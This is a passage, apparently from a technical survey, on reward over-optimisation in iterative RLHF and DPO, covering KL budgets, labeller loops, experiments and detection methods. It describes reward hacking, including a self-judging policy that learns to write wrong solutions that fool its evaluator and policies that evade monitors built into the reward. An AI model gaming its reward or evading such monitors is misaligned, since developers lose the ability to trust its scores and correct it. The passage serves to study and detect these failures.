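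Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is close to what is achievable. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which requires no more than M comparisons. This gives a complete ranking of these answers, so a policy can choose the best suitable one its budget allows. For large budgets and datasets, this comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result, because each answer appears in many comparisons and its share of wins still gives a good ranking.

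The KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. If p is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a budget of 4.1 nats and a gain of 2.9 standard deviations, while 300,000 support 8.7 nats and a gain of 4.2 standard deviations. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify drawing at most about ten times as many answers.

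The theorem sets a ceiling on true reward but does not predict a decline. In the idealised setting, the best proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, and optimising this proxy neither raises true reward above the ceiling nor lowers it. True reward declines in practice because real reward models do not compute this expectation and overrate some answers outside their data.

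### The test from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

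They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers by exp(score/β) to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each set-up, they fitted the peak gold rewards with a constant plus a multiple of one function of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation each fit explains. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

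| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak reward clearly grows much more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is far weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference was far from statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better when the labels were clean. The two functions are hard to tell apart because √log M differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Distinguishing them reliably would require a much wider range of M or far more precise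 measurements.

The test also departs from the theory. It increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the gain may come partly from covering more topics. None of the answers to the 128 new prompts had appeared in a comparison. In the theorem, such answers bring no gain, but a real reward model applies what it has learned to new text and starts with knowledge from pretraining. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it. However, the gold scores for individual prompts were somewhat skewed, so the pattern does not seem to require exactly normal rewards.

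Neither best-of-n nor tilting changed any policy's weights, so the result still needs to be tested with real training. Aouad and colleagues also list human preferences and adaptive data collection, where earlier results determine which answers to compare next, as future work.

### What counts as a comparison in a loop

Although Aouad and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, the theorem implies that a loop without new human labels cannot increase its budget by adding labels from a frozen reward model. M counts comparisons that contain information about people's preferences, and these labels add none. A loop that turns 10,000 human comparisons into a million model-labelled pairs therefore still has M = 10,000. With p at 1%, that supports a budget of 5.3 nats. Incorrectly counting all the pairs as human comparisons would give 9.9 nats.

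The extra pairs can still bring the policy closer to the ceiling that the original comparisons allow, which would be consistent with iterative DPO's gains over offline DPO from the same initial data. But they do not raise that ceiling, so they do not justify a larger budget. The budget covers the total distance from the original policy, so replacing the reference model at the start of a round does not reset it.

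Developers need outside information to raise the ceiling, such as an answer key or new human comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Because they choose those answers based on earlier results, they cannot use the theorem to calculate how much larger a budget the new comparisons support.

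## What repetition does to over-optimisation

Repeated rounds can make over-optimisation worse or better, depending on what the developer does with the labeller between rounds. The developer can leave it unchanged, retrain it every round on labels that contain outside information, or use the policy itself as the labeller.

### Three kinds of loop

In a frozen loop, one reward model labels every round. Its errors stay the same, so each round moves the policy further towards the answers the reward model overrates. If the developer also replaces the reference model each time, T rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/T, so the loop should behave like one long training run. The proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks and then falls.

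A retrained loop updates the reward model before each new round, using judgements of the policy's latest answers from people, a stronger model or an answer key. Answers that the reward model previously overrated enter its training data with correct labels. The gap between its scores and the answers' true quality should therefore shrink from round to round, provided the reward model learns each correction before the policy begins to exploit another error.

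In a self-judged loop, the policy scores its own answers, or a reward model learns from the policy's judgements. No outside information corrects errors in these judgements, and training can change the judge along with the answers. The proxy reward can then reach its maximum whether the gold reward rises or falls.

The earlier example of a reward model that scores only length also shows how the loops diverge. Let μ be the average length of the policy's answers, in standard deviations above the starting average, and suppose average quality changes by μ − 0.25μ². Quality is then highest at μ = 2. With β = 2, each round raises μ by half the number of points the reward model gives per standard deviation of length.

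The frozen reward model always awards 1 point. The retrained one awards 1 − 0.5μ, the number that best fits the quality of the policy's current answers. For the self-judged loop, assume that the policy's preference for length grows with its own answers, to 1 + 0.5μ. The table shows the change in average quality since the start.

| Rounds | Frozen | Retrained | Self-judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
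| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.97 | −2.29 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.99 | −14.69 |

After three rounds, the retrained loop ranks last because its reward for length shrinks as the answers approach the best length. It does not overtake the frozen loop until round five. Many experiments on iterative training stop after three rounds, so they may not show a later decline.

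Each step of the frozen loop also looks cautious, because it moves the policy only 0.125 nats from the previous round. But the divergence from the starting policy grows with the square of the number of rounds and reaches 8 nats after eight rounds. By then the proxy reward has risen by 4 points and quality has returned to its starting level.

The example favours the retrained loop because it assumes exact labels. The last column depends on how much the policy's length bias is assumed to grow. If the self-judge's scoring criteria stayed fixed, it would produce the same results as the frozen reward model.

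### Longer answers under a frozen labeller

*AIPO* used a frozen labeller, PairRM, in every round and found that answers grew longer. The effect was already visible after one round of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The policy averaged 1,623 characters per answer on AlpacaEval when it was trained on UltraFeedback's answers, and 2,198 when it was trained on its own answers to the same prompts, with PairRM ranking the answers in both cases. Training on its own answers gave an uncorrected win rate of 25.2%, compared with 16.4% for UltraFeedback's, but correcting for length changed these to 23.7% and 20.8%, so about two thirds of the apparent advantage came from length.

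Further rounds raised the benchmark scores and made the answers even longer. For comparison, *AIPO* lists a model that Snorkel AI trained iteratively from the same Mistral model, also with PairRM and prompts from UltraFeedback. The Snorkel model's answers averaged 2,736 characters.

The study's suspected cause is the DPO loss. When the policy had written both the chosen and rejected answers, their similarity score was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback's pairs. Training the policy to separate such similar answers may produce updates that are too large. With the same labeller, a modified loss slowed the growth in length, which supports this explanation.

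The labeller probably also contributes. When two answers differ in little else, a slight preference for length can decide the label, and a frozen reward model applies the same preference every round. The iterative experiments all used PairRM, so their results don't separate the two causes. Stronger starting models generally had fewer problems with length, so the labeller is not the only factor.

### Wrong labels over several rounds

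In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured how incorrect labels affect iterative DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds, using each round's policy as the reference model for the next. After each round, the policy answered the training prompts again, and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the new pairs. Fu and Xue then reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over that model.

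| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The share of reversed labels explains the last two rows. When half of the labels are reversed, they contain no information, so the policy's quality barely changes. When 70% are reversed, most labels favour the worse answer, so each round makes the policy worse.

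The decline with 10% wrong labels is more surprising, because the other 90% still favour the better answer. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to the changing reference model. Whatever the policy learns from wrong labels in one round becomes part of the reference for the next, so the KL penalty no longer pulls the policy away from it. Merging the policies of several rounds into the reference model prevented this decline in their experiment.

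A drop of 1.8 points on 1,000 test prompts could be chance. But the gold reward also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589, which is below its level after round one. On prompts from another dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. These measurements are all of the same policies, so one unlucky training run could still explain them.

Fu and Xue's experiment reversed different labels at random in each round, which lets some of the errors cancel, whereas a frozen reward model repeats its errors. In the noisiest test by Zhang and colleagues, a loop with a frozen reward model lost eight points between the first and third rounds. Fu and Xue's policy lost less than two points with half of the labels reversed. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with repeated errors doing more harm than random ones.

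Correct labels do not guarantee a stable loop either. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a loop that always uses its latest policy as the reference can oscillate forever.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A developer without new labels can still update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains it on the original comparisons, using importance weights to give more influence to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to write. This makes the reward model more accurate on the kinds of answers the policy now writes, and the resulting policies did better than those from standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

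Reweighting the original comparisons corrects an imbalance in the data but adds no information. If those comparisons contain no answers like the ones the policy now generates, reweighting cannot provide labels for the new answers.

### Four rounds with new gold labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how far new labels reduce over-optimisation. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions for experiments with simulated human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human labellers.

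In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. A new reward model was trained on these labels, and PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could easily over-optimise. The researchers ran nearly all set-ups with eight random seeds and measured the results on 2,000 unseen instructions.

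Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In round one, the average gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. In round four, the average stayed positive at such distances for policies that had restarted from the supervised model. The average proxy and gold scores also moved closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. When Wolf and colleagues compared whole score distributions instead of averages, the proxy and gold rewards still grew further apart in every round when the policy was far from the supervised model.

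Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's training data | latest round only; fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | all rounds pooled |
| Reward that the policy optimises | latest reward model; average or lowest score of all reward models; one model with averaged weights | little difference at 70 million parameters |
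| Policy's starting point | supervised model; latest policy; mixture of earlier weights | supervised model |

Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and already led in round two. Using a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone.

Pooling also gives the reward model more data, and the experiment does not separate this from the benefit of having answers from several rounds. By round four, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 for the others. Pooling may therefore have helped partly by passing a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found at about 2,000 comparisons. But recent answers also mattered, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse seen in round one, where the reward model had trained on the same number.

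Combining reward models was less useful than pooling data. At 70 million parameters, the combinations did not clearly beat the latest reward model. At 160 million, using the average or the lowest score of all the reward models came close to pooling by round four. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer.

The results depended heavily on the policy's starting point in each round. When training continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. When training restarted from the supervised model, with comparisons sampled in the same way, scores improved every round. Starting from a mixture of earlier weights also improved scores steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but they did not reach the scores from restarting, and the runs that had over-optimised most did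 not recover.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy. If a policy has narrowed to one flawed style, both answers in every new pair are likely to have the flaw, so even perfect labels contain little information about how to remove it. Restarting avoids this problem but discards the previous policy's training. Anthropic restarted from the supervised model in its 2022 loop. Iterative DPO normally continues from the latest policy. That was the worst option here, although DPO may behave differently from PPO with such a weak penalty.

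The gold model supplied 1,000 correct new labels every round, so each reward model could learn where the previous one had been wrong. The experiment therefore does not show that a loop without new labels would correct itself. If the old reward model had labelled the answers instead, the new one would have learned many of the same errors. The gold model also measured the results, so the labels and the standard of success came from the same source. With human labels, some errors would remain in the data.

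### Retraining a reward model for mathematics

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, retrained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, alongside a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. They judged a solution by its lowest-scoring step and paired the best solution with the worst for DPO. After each round, the policy solved the MATH training problems again, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, marked the steps. They then trained the reward model on these marks. In their single-round experiments, they also used the answer key to discard marks that contradicted the known result.

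The policy's average accuracy on four tests rose from 62.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three. The reward model's average score on ProcessBench, a collection of correct and faulty solutions to mathematics problems, rose from 73.6 to 80.0. This score is a weighted F1 with a maximum of 100. The table gives the scores for each source before round one and after round three.

| Source of problems | Detecting faulty solutions | Recognising correct ones | Combined |
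|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.1 → 73.4 | 97.9 → 96.2 | 66.4 → 83.8 |
| MATH | 62.5 → 81.9 | 88.2 → 80.0 | 72.9 → 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 77.5 → 83.8 | 64.3 → 53.7 | 73.0 → 73.6 |
| OmniMATH | 88.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 52.3 | 81.8 → 81.5 |

Retraining made the reward model stricter. On GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the problems in the loop, it caught many more faulty solutions and its labelling improved. On the two harder sources, it caught a few more faulty solutions but recognised fewer correct ones, so its combined score hardly changed.

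Tu and colleagues did not repeat the three rounds with a frozen reward model, so it is unclear how much retraining the reward model helped the policy. The closest evidence is a test in which the old and new reward models each helped to choose among 64 solutions from the current policy. Using the new model led to correct answers on two to four more of the 500 MATH problems (0.4 to 0.8 points). The old model was apparently still almost as good, so there was little over-optimisation to correct.

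In a separate experiment, pairs were labelled only by checking answers against an answer key, so the policy had no learned score to exploit. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's average accuracy on five tests rose from 32.0% to 44.5% in three rounds. With the sampling temperature kept at 0.7, accuracy stayed there for two more rounds and reached 46.2% in the sixth. Raising the temperature to 1.0 in round four and 1.2 in round six instead took it to 48.2%. Some of the tests are small, so differences of a point or two may be chance. But the results levelled off after three rounds without any reward-model error, so a plateau alone is not a sign of over-optimisation.

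### When corrections come too late

Retraining can fail even when every label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a cycle they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other answers that the reward model has not learned to score accurately.

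They trace the problem to an omission in the training objective. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will be its next training data. Taking this into account adds a second term to the reward. In a simplified version, where every answer has a true score U, the term is proportional to:

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

The difference r − U is how much the reward model overrates the answer. The squared gradient ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the reward model's weights. An overrated answer therefore loses value in advance because retraining will lower its score, and an underrated answer gains value because retraining will raise its score.

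Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a simulation without language. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space with a single best point, and a small neural network learned to predict a point's quality from a store of 50 labelled points. Without the second term, the policy approached the best point and then moved away from it, even though the labels were exact. This failure was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true quality. The small size of the store may also matter, since Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all comparisons.

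They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a reward model in which only the final layer could change. A language model judged the answers to 817 questions and preferred the policy trained with the second term to the ordinary one 440 times to 256, with the rest tied. That version calculated the term from the true preferences. A version that estimated the term from changes in the reward model won by only 242 to 201. Both comparisons were between trained policies, so they do not show whether ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start.

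### The policy as its own labeller

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically how a self-judged loop can fail when the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. Training then drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a policy gives one answer to a problem 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and draws enough samples that the more common answer always wins. During training, the average reward rises from 0.6 to 1. Accuracy rises from 60% to 100% if the more common answer is correct, but falls from 40% to zero if the less common one is. The reward rises the same way in both cases, so the developer can't use it to detect the fall in accuracy. The proof considers one prompt at a time, whereas in a real model, training on one problem also affects the answers to others.

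*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure in practice. The model that wrote the solutions also answered questions about their quality, and its answers determined the reward. Accuracy rose strongly at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes". Stopping earlier avoids the drop but does not fix the evaluator's weakness.

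Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of prompts prevented the collapse, and so did giving it on only 1%. The second result is surprising because a trick that fools the evaluator on the other 99% of prompts should still increase the average reward. The known answers may have delayed the collapse beyond the end of the experiment without removing its cause.

### A habit that outlived its reward

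A model's answers can also carry the effects of a reward to the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

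The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second investigation linked it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The model was instructed to use playful language for this personality, which explains part of the difference.

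OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is the share of datasets, not of answers, and it does not show how large the advantage was.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other, and describes how reusing the answers can strengthen it:

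1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses these words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Imitating these examples makes the model still more likely to use the words.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

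OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

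OpenAI measured the reward's preference for the words, how often the words appeared, and their presence in the fine-tuning data. It inferred the spread beyond Nerdy and the effect of reusing answers, but did not test either by training one model with the reward or the reused answers and another without them. Use of the words rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy instructions, which fits this explanation, but another reward that favoured the same words everywhere could also produce that pattern.

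Mentions fell after March, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because withdrawing a personality that produces two thirds of the mentions lowers the total even if the model stays the same. The increase in GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. It does not show that the reused answers were responsible, because GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the old reward before OpenAI removed it.

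If reused answers did contribute, the case shows that restarting from a supervised model does not always work, though it was the most robust option in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Their supervised model was trained on data that existed before the loop began. If a developer adds answers from earlier policies to the supervised data, a restart can bring back the habits it was meant to remove.

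## Detecting over-optimisation

The proxy reward rises during training whether the answers get better or worse, so developers cannot detect over-optimisation from it alone. They have to compare it with something that training does not directly optimise, such as another scorer's ratings, the model's distance from the initial model, or the wording of the answers.

### An independent score

The most direct check is to evaluate the policy using people, a stronger model or an answer key that had no part in training. After each round, the policy answers a fixed set of held-out prompts, and its answers are compared with the starting model's. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the independent score levels off or falls, that is a warning sign of over-optimisation.

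Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, recorded this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy that wrote short stories. The labeller was a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. This one reasoned about the answers first. The researchers used online DPO to train the policy on the verdicts. Every ten steps, they saved a sample of stories, which the labeller and a separate 32-billion-parameter gold judge compared with stories from other steps. The researchers then converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64% and a lead of 300 means 85%.

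Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own labeller rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The labeller's ratings imply that the later version should beat the earlier one 72% of the time, compared with 15% under the gold judge's ratings.

A rating from a single checkpoint can be misleading. Between steps 450 and 460, this policy's gold rating fell from 577 to 501, while the rating of a policy with an untrained labeller rose from 414 to 542, reversing their order. Developers therefore need to test several checkpoints and use enough prompts. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points with 200 comparisons, and still about ±3 with 1,000.

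A widening gap between the proxy and the independent score does not by itself show harm, because the proxy overstates the gain even while the answers are still improving, as it does in best-of-n selection on a noisy score. If both scores level off together, the model may simply have learned all it can from the loop's prompts.

The check misses any error that both scorers share, and shared errors are likely if the scorers come from the same base model or learned from the same comparisons. It also weakens if the independent scorer influences training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitors whose verdicts enter the reward can fail later in training, because the policy learns forms of misbehaviour that they don't detect. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by the independent score has a similar but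 milder effect, since it favours checkpoints that the scorer happens to overrate. A small sample of human judgements, kept back until the end, guards against this.

### Distance from the first model

The KL divergence can be measured without a second labeller. The usual estimate is an average of log-ratios over sampled answers. Individual log-ratios can be negative, so a small sample may give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. Many training programs therefore average q − 1 − log q instead, where q = π₀(y|x) / π(y|x). This quantity has the same expected value and is never negative.

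In iterative training, the developer needs to measure the policy's divergence from both the previous round's policy and the first model, because they cannot simply add up the figures for single rounds. In the earlier example of a policy that changes only the length of its responses, two rounds of 2.5 nats each put it 10 nats from the start. Wolf and colleagues saw divergence compound in this way when they started each round from the latest policy or from a mixture of earlier weights.

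A sudden jump in KL divergence within a round suggests that the policy has found something new to exploit. Growth in the total divergence with no gain in the independent score suggests that the extra movement is not improving the policy. But KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether it moved in a good direction. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 in a separate experiment, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 and the recorded divergence at that peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89, so the policy that moved furthest was also the one the gold judge rated highest. The recorded divergences were smoothed, so other developers cannot use them as a limit.

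KL divergence can also stay low when a policy is badly over-optimised. If the proxy reward has heavy-tailed error, a policy can raise it greatly by changing a tiny share of its answers.

### Disagreement between reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons, but with different random seeds, tend to agree on answers that resemble their training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement can therefore show when the policy has moved beyond that data. Because each model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, the developer should subtract each model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt before computing the standard deviation across the models.

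Suppose three reward models score the policy's answer higher than the reference answer by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points. The average lead is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Two rounds later, the leads are −0.5, 1.0 and 4.0. The apparent improvement in the average, to 1.5, comes entirely from the third model. The first model now scores the reference answer higher, and the standard deviation has risen to 2.3.

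Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence about over-optimisation than disagreement is. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that policies could still exploit a set of reward models when all the models made similar errors. Sets of models from separate pretraining runs did better than sets that differed only in fine-tuning. If every model learned from the same data that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a padded answer, and the standard deviation of their scores will stay small. A good answer in an unusual style can also make the models disagree and raise a false alarm.

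### Comparing whole score distributions

Averages can hide trouble among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared all the proxy scores with all the gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Every 300 training steps, the policy answered the 2,000 held-out instructions, and both reward models scored the answers. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since two reward models that differ only in scale and offset rank policies identically. They then estimated:

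MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are the proxy scores of two different answers, and g and g′ are gold scores. The function k measures how close two scores are. Wolf and colleagues used k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets the distance at which scores count as different. If the two distributions match, scores are as close across the two sets as within them, and the result is near zero.

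In their experiment, the discrepancy first fell and then revealed the renewed gap far from the supervised model that the average scores had hidden.

MMD can miss serious errors in the proxy because it compares the two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer. Suppose the scores are spread symmetrically and the proxy ranks every answer in the reverse of the gold order. The two distributions are then identical and the discrepancy is zero, although the proxy is wrong about every pair. Rescaling the scores separately at each checkpoint would also remove any change in their averages. The method already needs both scores for every answer, so computing their rank correlation, which would be −1 in the reversed example, takes almost no extra work.

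In practice nobody has gold scores, so an independent scorer has to supply them, with the same risk of shared errors as before.

### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and then turns that list into a score. Two answers with the same score can have very different representations. InfoRM, which Yuchun Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses these differences to look for over-optimisation. It is trained to compress the representation, keeping what helps to predict preferences and discarding the rest. Miao and colleagues found that over-optimised answers tended to be outliers in this compressed space, far from the supervised model's answers.

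Their detection index, the cluster separation index, groups the policy's answers into clusters. For each cluster i, it finds the distance dᵢ from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer by the supervised model, and multiplies it by the number of answers in the cluster, nᵢ:

CSI = Σ nᵢ × dᵢ

Suppose that 90 of 100 answers lie in a cluster 0.5 units from the nearest supervised answer, and the other 10 lie in a cluster 8 units away. The index is the sum of these distances, 45 + 80 = 125. If the distant cluster grows to 40 answers, the index rises to 30 + 320 = 350. A sharp rise like this is the warning sign of over-optimisation. The index also depends on the number of answers, so the developer has to use the same number each time.

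The successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), replaces the clusters with a statistical test. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation h lies from the average μ of the supervised model's answers, relative to how much those answers vary in that direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

S is the covariance matrix of the supervised model's representations. In a two-dimensional example with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and no correlation, an answer 4 units from the mean has D² = 16 in the narrow direction and 1.8 in the wide direction. If the representations follow a normal distribution, only 1% of the supervised model's answers exceed 9.2, so a test with that threshold would flag only the answer in the narrow direction. The signal is the share of the policy's answers that the test flags. In this example, about 1% is normal, and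 a rise to 20% warrants investigation.

Both indices use the supervised model's answers as their baseline. A policy that has learned to write much better answers may also move away from that baseline, so someone has to read the outliers before concluding that the policy is over-optimised. Both indices also rely on the compressed space of the reward model that the policy is exploiting. If the reward model has learned to ignore a difference between two answers, such as a false date in a fluent paragraph, their representations may be almost the same.

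### Length, format and vocabulary

The signals that are easiest to collect come from the text of the policy's answers. After each round, the policy answers the same prompts at the same sampling temperature, and a script records the average length, the length of the longest tenth of answers, the share with lists or headings, the most common opening lines and the frequency of each word. A steady trend in one direction over several rounds suggests over-optimisation more strongly than a single change does.

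To see whether length explains a rise in the proxy reward, the developer can compare scores on prompts where the old and new answers are about equally long. If the new answers do not score higher on these prompts, most of the gain came from length.

Comparing word counts produces many false alarms. If none of 50,000 distinct words has changed in frequency, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will still flag about 2,500 of them. Repeating the count on a second set of prompts and keeping only the words flagged both times would reduce that to about 125. Rare words require more text to distinguish a real rise from chance.

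Counting repeated text across many outputs can reveal problems that pairwise comparisons miss. In one set-up that Raychev and colleagues tested, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect that almost every other story opened the same way. A fall in the number of distinct answers to one prompt is a related sign, but a policy can vary its answers to each prompt and still open them all with the same line.

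None of these counts detects a false claim written in an ordinary style, and many changes in them are harmless. For example, a policy that learns to explain its reasoning will write longer answers.

### Why a fixed test set is a weak guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs. This doesn't measure its accuracy on the answers the policy will write later, which is what matters for training. Suppose two reward models are each 90% accurate on the test set. One makes its mistakes at random, and the other is wrong about every pair that contains a certain trick, which appears in 10% of the test pairs. If the policy learns to use the trick during training, so that it appears in 60% of new pairs, the second model's accuracy on those new pairs drops to 40%, while the first model's stays at 90%.

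Labelling errors also differ in how much they change the policy. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing one label changes the gradient of the DPO loss by β × ∇Δ, where Δ is the log-ratio of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair, so two labellers with the same error rate can move a policy in different directions.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Sunghwan Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of test best predict over-optimisation. Tests predicted it better when the chosen and rejected answers differed in little except correctness, when the test compared a wide range of answers instead of a single pair per prompt, and when the answers came from many different models. However, the tests that tracked over-optimisation most closely predicted some other measures of performance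 less well. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the degree of over-optimisation as a useful tool for designing tests rather than the final goal.

In iterative training, the simplest improvement is to refresh the test set every round with response pairs from the latest policy, using labels that do not come from the reward model. Meta's reward models for its chat characters lost accuracy rapidly, which shows why the test set needs refreshing.

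### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

In their main experiment, published in October 2026, Raychev and colleagues tested whether a more accurate labeller also trains a better policy. They first trained a gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then had the gold judge relabel other story pairs and used these labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

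Half of the judges gave only a verdict and were trained with supervised fine-tuning. The others reasoned before giving a verdict and were trained with GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every model size. At 4 billion parameters, training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

The researchers then used each judge to label new stories during online DPO. Each judge compared every pair of stories in both orders, and the training program discarded pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out. The table gives the peak gold rating of policies trained with direct judges minus that of policies trained with reasoning judges.

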